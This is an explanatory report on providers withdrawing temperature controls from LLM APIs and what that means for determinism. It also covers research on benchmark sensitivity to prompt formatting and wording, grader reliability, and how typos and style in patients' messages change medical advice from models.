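Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, demonstrates the effect of setting a seed in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*. The example prompts GPT-4o three times for a story about how the universe began, at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 50 tokens. Without a seed, the three stories diverge after their first four words. With the seed set to 42, the first two stories are identical, and the third matches them for 19 words.

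Microsoft promises only a "best effort" and warns that outputs can still vary when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers vary more. This fits the batching explanation, since the fingerprint presumably does not record how many other requests were in the batch.

### How the setting disappeared

OpenAI's reasoning models were the first to drop the temperature setting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer posted an error showing that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and supported only the default value of 1. Another participant wrote that the same restriction applied to the earlier reasoning models o1 (2024), o3 and o4-mini. A chat version of GPT-5 accepted a temperature when a third participant tested it, but it did not accept tools, so it could not have made a booking.

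Google began with advice in its *Gemini 3 developer guide*, which covers a family of models released in November 2025. The guide "strongly" recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause the model to repeat itself (looping) or perform worse on complex mathematics and reasoning.

Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let developers set temperature or top-p, but not both. From Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value produced a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request. Anthropic tells developers who had used temperature zero for determinism that this setting "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

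Customers could easily have missed the change. In its launch announcement for Opus 4.7, Anthropic named two changes worth planning for, both about token use, and linked to a migration guide for the rest. Most of Anthropic's software libraries still defined the withdrawn settings, so code that used those settings could pass automatic checks and fail only when it ran.

Google followed on 21 July 2026 by deprecating all three settings, meaning that developers should stop using them. Two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the settings. Google said the change would apply to all later Gemini models and that future generations would return an error. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, should therefore offer no control over temperature either.

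Anthropic continues this policy with its current Claude models. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the three settings, and the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says they return an error. The Sonnet guide also implies that Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models still accept them.

| Model | Effect of setting temperature to zero |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 | Error |
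| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Accepted, with no guarantee of identical output |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accepted, against Google's advice |
| Gemini 2.5 models | Accepted, but only past users have access |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | Error, according to developers |
| GPT-4.1 | Accepted, according to developers |
| Open-weight models on a team's own server | Accepted |

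It is less clear whether OpenAI's later models allow control over temperature. A comparison posted on Google's developer forum lists GPT-5.6 as allowing full control, but it wrongly lists Claude Opus 4.8 as doing so too. The quickest way to check the GPT-6 models is to send a request with the temperature set to zero and see whether it fails.

Open-weight models are the safest choice for a team that needs to set the temperature. Their developers publish the weights, so a team with suitable hardware can run the model and sample its output with its own software. The Feynman experiment used an open-weight model. Hosted open-weight models may also keep the setting. One user in the forum discussion reports moving from Gemini to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because it still lets users set temperature and top-p.

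### Settings that vanish without an error

A developer who gets an error at least learns that the setting no longer works. If the provider ignores the setting instead, the application keeps running and its output becomes more variable.

Google's documentation for Gemini 3.5 Flash already discouraged using these settings, but a user in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* reports that the API still accepted them. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it would automatically redirect requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, which ignores the settings. If the user was right, an application that ran on 3.5 Flash at temperature zero lost that setting without any change to its code.

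Intermediaries that pass requests on to several providers can also hide the problem. When a developer sets a temperature for Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, OpenRouter silently drops it and the request succeeds, though Anthropic would have rejected the same request if sent directly. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Sonnet 5. LiteLLM, another intermediary, instead warns users that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for a non-default temperature or top-p.

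Agno, a toolkit for building agents, had a bug that dropped the temperature setting when it was exactly 0. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), the code that checked whether a temperature had been set treated 0 as no value, so the request ran at Anthropic's default, near 1. Agno fixed the bug in May 2026, a month after Opus 4.7 began rejecting a temperature of 0.

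A developer can detect a dropped setting by repeating a request whose margin is small. With the restaurant probabilities, ten runs at temperature 1 would all give the same date only about 0.1% of the time, whereas under greedy decoding they would normally match. A request with one obvious answer is a poor test because it gives the same output either way.

### Reasons and objections

Google's stated reason is that it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature. The guide gives no measurements, but the warning about looping is plausible. Once a model has repeated a passage, it tends to assign a high probability to repeating it again, and greedy decoding has no random draw that could break the cycle. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so it has many chances to start looping. Training may add to the problem, because if a model was trained on its own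 answers sampled at temperature 1, a much lower temperature produces text unlike those answers.

Anthropic gives no reason in the part of its guide that describes the removal. It correctly notes that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs, but that doesn't explain the removal, since an imperfect control can still be useful. A participant in the GPT-5 thread also found no justification from OpenAI and speculated that its models adjust their own sampling.

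The fullest objection is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, by an anonymous paying customer on Google's forum. The customer argues that a support chatbot needs a temperature of 0.1 to 0.3 and that marketing copy benefits from 0.8 to 1.2. Some companies generate versions of a text at several temperatures and test which one works best. Researchers need to know the sampling settings to repeat each other's experiments, and safety testers want to see how a model behaves across a range of temperatures. The customer suggests that Google keep the settings for verified, paying developers and give three to six months' notice of such changes.

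The post overstates some of what customers lost. Temperature zero did not make code or data extraction perfectly reproducible on a shared server, though the post treats it as necessary for that. The arguments about research and deliberate variety are stronger. Asking a model for more surprising copy does not change the probabilities by a known amount, and researchers cannot easily compare the effect across models.

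The complaints about notice are also partly justified. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer objects that Anthropic made the change on the day of release, with no transition period, and asks how to replace temperature zero. Participants in the GPT-5 thread report that the restriction broke their code and that they went back to GPT-4.1. However, Anthropic's change affected an application only when its developer switched to the new model, while Google's rerouting in October gave developers less choice.

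### What a lower temperature achieves

Accuracy and repeatability need separate tests. Joshi and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature on accuracy, because they also varied the number of answers. Google's warning about performance is a reasonable guide for Gemini 3, but weak grounds for a general rule about other models.

The effect on repeatability is easier to work out. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the logits do not change between runs. If the margin is $m$ and the temperature is $T$, the leading token has the probability

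$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m/T)},$$

and two independent runs choose different tokens with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Margin in logits | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| 1 | 39% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.5% | Below 0.001% |

Lowering the temperature makes output much more consistent when one option is clearly more likely, but it helps little with a near-tie such as "next Friday". The benefit grows with the length of the output. If a tool call contains ten tokens with a margin of 3, and all the others are certain, two runs produce the same call about 39% of the time at temperature 1 and 95% of the time at 0.5. Developers who found their applications steadier at a low temperature were probably right.

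### Instructions in place of a setting

To improve determinism without temperature, Google advises developers to put explicit rules for their use case in the system instruction, the text that accompanies every request. Anthropic also recommends using prompts to guide its models. Both companies recommend schemas for developers who need a fixed output format.

The restaurant's rule might be "When a customer says 'next' and a weekday, use the date in the following calendar week". Suppose this raises the logit of 18 December by 5, from 1.9 to 6.9, without changing the others. At temperature 1, the model then picks the 18th about 99% of the time. Without the rule, greedy decoding would pick the 11th because its logit was 0.1 higher. A rule lets the restaurant decide which reading applies, or have the model ask the customer whenever a date has two readings.

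So a good instruction can do more than temperature zero for an ambiguity that the developer has foreseen. It does not help with unforeseen cases, where a low temperature would have given some protection. An instruction also cannot make the output repeatable. Even when one outcome has a 99% probability, about one booking in a hundred goes another way, and a developer who replays a customer's request may not see the original mistake.

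The newer reasoning controls do not replace the temperature setting. Anthropic's "effort" setting, which has five levels, and Google's thinking level limit how much a model reasons before it answers, but neither fixes which tokens the model samples. More reasoning might make the date more consistent between runs, but it also adds tokens at which two runs can diverge.

Anthropic has also removed a control over tool calls. Developers could once require the model to call a particular function, such as `book_table`, but Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 reject that requirement. Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the prompt instead, but notes that the model can then answer without calling it. Two runs may now differ in whether they make a tool call at all. The change helps when a booking is ambiguous, because a model that must call `book_table` cannot first ask which Friday the customer means.

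Wording also matters more when developers control a model through text instead of settings. Unlike a temperature of 0.2, which has the same definition in every request, an instruction can be worded in several ways that mean the same to a developer but are different inputs to the model. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, it said the model follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so prompts written for those models can give unexpected results.

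## Benchmark prompts with changed formatting and wording, and the dispute over grading

Developers who control a model through text need to know how much the exact text matters. Most of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers change the layout or wording of the prompts but keep the questions the same, then compare the scores. Early experiments found very large effects. Since 2025, researchers have disputed how much of the effect came from the models and how much came from graders that marked correct answers as wrong.

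### Colons, spaces and capital letters

The best-known experiment left every word alone. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts: separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of list numbering. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new case. In one of the 53 tasks, the model reads a short passage and decides whether a stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Two of the formats were:

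```
passage:{text}            passage {text}
answer:{label}            answer {label}
```

LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta, labelled 4.3% of the passages correctly with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four equally common labels would score about 25%, so with the colons the model consistently chose wrong labels. On another task, writing the field names in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

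A small grammar defines which formats count as equivalent. It allows changes to the separator after "passage", the capitalization and the spacing between fields, but it does not allow another word in place of "passage". The *spread* of a task is the accuracy of its best format minus the accuracy of its worst.

Testing every format on every question would be expensive, so the group's program, FormatSpread, treats each format like a slot machine with an unknown payout. If format $i$ has given $S_i$ correct answers in $N_i$ attempts, the program draws a plausible accuracy for it from a probability distribution:

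$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a starting guess. To find the best format, the program tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions, updates the counts and draws again, so it soon stops testing poor formats. It uses half of its tests this way and the other half to find the worst format, by testing the one with the lowest draw each time. For a task with 320 formats and 2,500 questions, 5% of the possible tests were enough to estimate the spread to within 2 points.

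Sclar and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Later papers usually quote 76 points, the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models were also sensitive to formatting. With 320 formats per task, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88, and GPT-3.5 had a median of 6 and a maximum of 56.

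A spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it grows with the number of formats tried and overstates what a developer loses by picking an ordinary one. Good formats are still hard to find. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, and improving a format step by step didn't work. Across two small edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would by chance.

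In a booking assistant, the customer types only the sentence and the developer chooses the layout around it, so formatting doesn't vary from one customer to the next. It becomes a risk when the developer reformats the template or switches to a new model.

### Paraphrases and model rankings

For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for benchmark tasks, then checked the paraphrases by hand and kept about 4,400. The study covers 6.5 million test cases, 39 tasks and 20 models, including four OpenAI models that were tested only on a small scale.

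Paraphrasing an instruction often changed which model ranked first. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with a paraphrase of it. For 15 of 25 tasks, the researchers found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings. Changing a single word could also greatly affect accuracy. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction asking for a word without a given letter lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average, but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of the same model, by 46.

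Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should use many prompts, and that the right summary depends on who needs it. They propose the accuracy with the best instruction (MaxP), the average over all instructions (AvgP), and a score that combines the two:

$$\text{CPS} = \text{MaxP} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP})\bigr).$$

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B reached 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged only 0.17, so its combined score is $0.74 \times 0.43 \approx 0.32$. The maximum is relevant to the restaurant's own instructions, because the developer can find the best wording, check it on fresh requests and keep it. The average is a better guide to text the developer doesn't control, such as the customer's sentence.

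In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, published in September 2025, Su, Zhang and colleagues changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 16 to 29 points for four open-weight models and by 46 points for GPT-4o. The researchers could put any of three competing models in first place by choosing the separator.

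Most separators gave much higher scores than the worst one. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark but averaged 69% across all 30 separators. The effect also varied by benchmark, and the spread was only 2 to 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the researchers added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Llama-3.1-70B's average accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 52.2% to 77.8%.

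### Correct answers marked wrong

The same month, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity was measurement error. Older benchmarks grade by fixed rules. Some look for an exact string, while others compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and count the highest as its choice, without checking what the model writes. Both methods can fail when a prompt leads the model to phrase its answer differently. A model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" may give the letter "B" little probability as its next token, and the ranking of the four letters at that point may be a poor predictor of which option it will choose.

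The group wrote 12 prompt templates for each kind of test and ran seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six benchmarks cover school and graduate science, mathematics, short factual questions and questions about stories. They graded the answers by the usual rules where these existed, then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

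For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy under the old grading rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Regrading cut the standard deviation to 0.5 points. It also cut the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from the FormatSpread era, from 14 points to 2.

The rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average correlation between the model rankings from any two templates, where 1 means the same order. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

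| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, model as grader | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

MATH is a useful control because its fixed grading rules recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, so they rarely reject a correct answer because of its form. Regrading made almost no difference on MATH, which supports the claim that careless grading caused the instability on the other benchmarks.

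Later work also supports part of the argument. For tests that rank answer options by probability, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its original wording. This narrowed gaps between scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on another benchmark, a much smaller correction than the one for Gemma-2.

### Answers that still change after regrading

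Hua and colleagues read the last column of the table as evidence of stability. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under every template, while on the other 27% the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Even for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy hardly changed, the result varied between templates on 14% of the questions.

The two findings are compatible because gains and losses cancel in an average, as they did when server load changed a model's answers. The average is good enough for a researcher ranking models, but it hides individual errors that matter to customers, such as a wrong booking.

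Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, counted these changes directly. They reworded 1,500 problems from three benchmarks, about 20 times each on average, and used a model to discard rewordings that altered the correct answer. Another model graded the answers and accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same. One problem was to add up the thicknesses of four books. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the right total, 188 mm, for the original text and for a version that began "Would you be so kind as to calculate". When a rewording broke the problem into a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

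GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest of the eight models tested, answered 94.8% of the school mathematics problems correctly in their original wording. Its score drops to 38.0% if a problem counts only when the model gets the original and every rewording right, and rises to 99.0% if getting any one version right is enough. Stronger models had more correct answers that rewording could turn wrong, while weak models sometimes gained more correct answers than they lost.

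A model's score could fall to 38% even if each rewording broke only about 4.5% of its correct answers. With 20 rewordings per problem and independent failures, $0.948 \times 0.955^{20} \approx 0.38$. The result also depends on which models wrote, checked and graded the material. On average, rewording broke at least one correct answer on 45.9% of problems in the main set-up, but on only 34.0% when Qwen3-30B was used for all three tasks. The researchers did not compare the grader with human judgement.

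Non-determinism probably also accounts for some of these changes. Thakur and colleagues asked each version once at temperature zero and attributed every change to the wording. Hua and colleagues also relied on greedy decoding to make outputs repeatable. However, in the test by Xin and colleagues, server load alone changed about 2.5% of final answers. That is small compared with most of the reported changes, but not compared with 4.5% per rewording.

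### Models and programs as graders

If a model does the grading, the wording of its own instructions may affect the marks. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, take up this question in reply to Hua and colleagues. Their test also separates wording from non-determinism. Each of 25 models judges an item with one instruction, then again with the same instruction, and then with a reworded one. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" becomes "Is the following statement accurate?" The cost of rewording is

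$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement across repeats}.$$

Rewording the prompt reduced the agreement between a model's answers by an average of 5.7 percentage points for yes/no judgements of facts and 18.1 points for ratings of a summary's coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The average drop was 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant passage and 4.5 points for choosing the better reply. Newer models varied widely. On coherence, agreement fell by 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The averages exclude any model whose answers agreed on fewer than 90% of repeats. Rewording can't reduce agreement much when it is already low, so such a model would look less sensitive to wording than it is.

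*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared how consistently models and people grade when their instructions are reworded. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Five grader models scored 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same. With reworded instructions, their average was 0.40 in the main results, although the text also gives 0.24. Human annotators given the same rewordings scored 0.80. Combining a model's verdicts from five wordings made grading much more stable, at five times the cost. A cheaper version kept 86% of the full method's robustness for about twice the cost of a single verdict.

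These results weaken the case for trusting a single grader model, but they do not overturn the main finding of Hua and colleagues. Their grader was given the correct answer and used the same instructions throughout, an easier task than rating coherence. Random grading mistakes would also tend to increase the variation between templates. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when it graded itself and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded it. A grader that accepted wrong answers too readily could hide variation, but Hua and colleagues' grader agreed closely with the human graders on every benchmark except the one about stories.

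Some measures don't require knowing the correct answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues only check whether two verdicts match. POSIX, a sensitivity index from 2024, measures how much the likelihood of a response changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original. It can detect shifts too small to change the output. In the restaurant example, a rewording that lowers the probability of 11 December from 0.49 to 0.47 would affect the index even if greedy decoding still chose that date. ProSA, also from 2024, is based on how performance varies between prompts, so it needs correct answers, and any grading errors affect its results.

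Strict grading is easier to justify when a program reads the output. Suppose a new template makes the booking assistant write "Friday 11 December" in the date field instead of "2026-12-11". Hua and colleagues' grader would accept both, but the booking software may reject the first, leaving the customer without a table. The old string-matching rules are therefore a fairly good model of an interface that cannot correct the format of an output. If other software guarantees the format, these failures disappear, but the assistant can still enter the wrong date in the correct format, an error that regrading cannot remove.

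### Factual questions, opinions and newer models

A model's answer is less likely to change with the wording when the question has one correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) compared factual questions with questions about opinions and values, such as items from the World Values Survey. It tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. *Consistency* here is the share of prompt variants that produce the model's most common answer to a question.

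| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Add spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Change the option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Change the layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Reorder the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Overall, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. Changing the words had less effect than changing the layout, which fits the large effects in FormatSpread. The figures for reordered options may understate consistency. The researchers describe translating new option labels back to their original meanings. If they did not do the same for reordered options, a model that always chose the same answer would look inconsistent because the answer's letter changed.

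With an ambiguous request such as "next Friday", as with an opinion question, the model may treat small cues in the prompt as hints about which answer to choose. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, found an extreme case when they gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models, with each prompt describing a person for the model to imitate. For a substantial share of the questions, neutral changes such as replacing the options 1 to 5 with A to E affected the answers more than changing the person did. These results are based on token probabilities, the kind of evidence that Hua and colleagues distrust, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

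Strong reasoning models can be very stable on clear questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test in three ways: with a plain request, with detailed instructions to reason like an expert tutor, and with an order to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. When averages are this high, few individual results can have changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the questions wrong with the plain request and 1.4% with the tutor instructions, so its result can have changed on at most 2.6% of them. Two small models, which scored between 57% and 63%, also had similar averages in all three conditions, but many of their individual results could have changed.

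Newer models still fail in particular formats. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With solved examples in the prompt, the model was right in 83 of 154 cases (53.9%). Without the examples, and asked only for "Yes" or "No", it was right in 143 (92.9%). Strict grading is an unlikely explanation, because the model answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions with the examples and to 45.5% without them. Removing examples changes more than the wording, so this is not a pure case of prompt sensitivity, but it shows that a prompt that looks more helpful can make a recent model much less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored above 87% on the same task.

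Wording can matter even more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (November 2026) has models describe life on another planet and scores how far the descriptions depart from familiar forms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under four of six wordings and lower under the other two. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07. Each model wrote only ten answers per rewording, so some of these differences are due to sampling variation.

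The large prompt-sensitivity figures from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how current models handle clear factual questions. The risk of sensitivity is greatest when the answer is a matter of choice or the prompt has an unusual format.

### Training a model to ignore wording

Developers can also try to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning a model on several phrasings of each task. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam), Sadrieh (2026) examines why this works less well than one might expect.

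During training, each example produces a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to every weight. Different phrasings of the same example can push a weight in opposite directions. Sadrieh found this conflict in 57% of the trainable weights. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels about a fifth of their magnitude.

Sadrieh's first method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction in which most phrasings move each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. Suppose three phrasings produce adjustments of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 to one weight. The ordinary average is +0.1, but Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.3 and applies +0.3. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops random adjustments instead of the smallest ones and scales up the rest to compensate.

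In tests on four models from two families, the two methods nearly halved the variance of results on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 29%, so considerable sensitivity remains. The gain applies to models trained by adjusting all their weights, which takes more memory than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. Simply training on more phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make individual results steadier. Methods that penalise a model for responding differently to two phrasings worked on material like the training data but carried over poorly to other tasks.

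Su and colleagues tried a simpler approach, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with randomly chosen separators, but the model did not become less sensitive to the separator. They suspect this was because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

The thesis also shows why choosing a good template is only a partial remedy. On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the specific combination of phrasing and example. The template that works best overall can therefore still be the wrong one for a given request, and a developer who tests only average accuracy will miss this.

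This training requires access to the model's weights, which most developers who rent a model do not have. It also requires training pairs that have the same meaning. "Book a table for next Friday" and "reserve a table for next Friday" should lead to the same date, but "this Friday" and "next Friday" often should not, despite differing by one word. If the training data treated them as equivalent, the model could learn to ignore a difference that matters to the customer.

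## Typos and informal style in patients' messages

Developers cannot control what users type. People misspell words, skip capitals and write in a hurry or a panic. Patients' messages are useful for studying how this affects a model's answers, because a changed answer can lead someone who needs a doctor to stay at home.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited patients' messages in ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged, then checked whether four models still gave the same advice. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

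### Nine edits to a message

The messages came from two collections. OncQA pairs GPT-4's summaries of invented cancer patients with a question from each patient, and AskaDocs contains posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. The researchers excluded cases that depend on the patient's sex, such as ovarian or prostate cancer, leaving 61 messages from OncQA and 147 from AskaDocs.

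One of the messages begins, "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days." A simple program made five of the edits. For typos, it inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which produced "over the pastV feWw days". The other four edits were extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions, exclamation marks in place of full stops, all lower case, and all capitals.

Llama-3-8B made the other four changes. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, added uncertain language ("I think I've developed a rash") or added colourful language ("Oh god, I've developed a rash").

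Each model answered every version of a message three times at temperature 0.7. Llama-3-8B reduced each answer to a yes or no on three questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test or a referral. Answers at this temperature vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers measured how often the advice changed when they repeated the original message and subtracted that rate from the rate for the altered messages.

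The table shows the results for self-management advice, in percentage points above the rate for repeats. The last column covers only messages for which the researchers had a clinician's advice for comparison.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
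| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every edit changed this advice more often than repeating the message did. Advice on visits was steadier, with increases of 0.9 to 5.4 points.

Typos made the advice on self-management less stable but did not clearly make it less cautious. Changes towards less care rose by 1.0 point (± 2.6), and changes away from recommending a visit rose slightly, by 1.9 points.

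MIT News reported in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that all nine edits increased suggestions of self-management by 7 to 9%. In the paper, that range describes changes in either direction. Changes towards self-management increased by between 1.0 and 6.5 points.

Average accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out. The models lost accuracy in a separate test, where they named the disease in 1,333 written cases, most of them from medical exams. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the model read the case as written and by 6.5 points when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. Averaged over all the edits, the losses were 7.5 and 7.6 points, respectively. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

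When messages contained extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 points higher for female patients than for male patients. Under most of the edits, the models also wrongly advised women against a visit more often than they did men.

The typos are more frequent and less natural than most real ones. Changing 3% of characters misspells roughly one word in six, and people rarely type "pastV". In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only about 14% of health searches contain a typo. The results also provide little evidence about greedy decoding. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues repeated part of the test at temperature zero. They assume in the text that the advice never changed for unedited messages, but their table lists a 24% rate of change for those messages. Typos raised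 that rate by less than 1 percentage point.

### The comparison with clinicians

In *The Medium is the Message*, clinicians supplied the correct answers but never saw the edited messages. The researchers told MIT News that, in follow-up work, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. That work appears to be *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which tested changes of gender and style but not typos. The participants it calls clinicians were 36 medical students.

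The students' answers scored higher than the models' on *mutual information*, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the edited one. This is a poor measure of stability here, because a model that answers "no" to every message scores zero even though its answer never changes: there is no variation to predict. The models almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so their low scores may partly reflect one-sided answers.

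Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) made a better comparison in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and tested five newer models, again changing only gender and tone. They took the majority verdict of three physicians on the original message as the correct answer. GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%, although the physicians' figure is probably inflated because their own votes decided what was correct.

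Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, never lost more than 3.6 points, but it was the least accurate to begin with.

An edit might also change a message's medical meaning and so justify different advice. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over all the edits, accuracy on these cases fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but it could hardly have changed much, because the cases were selected for a stable majority verdict. The result still shows that models change their advice even when the physicians' majority verdict stays the same.

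The changes went in the opposite direction from those in 2025. The newer models tended to recommend care that patients did not need, and the edits often strengthened this tendency. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that informal writing generally leads to less care. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues had warned that the direction of a change might not be reliable.

### Whether newer models do better

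The available studies do not settle this. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (June 2026), Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, all at most slightly newer than the models in the 2025 study. The test took 100 medical exam questions and replaced medical terms with synonyms or restructured the sentences. GPT-3.5 gave a valid response 99.2% of the time with the original questions, 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with restructured sentences. The other models' rates fell by similar amounts.

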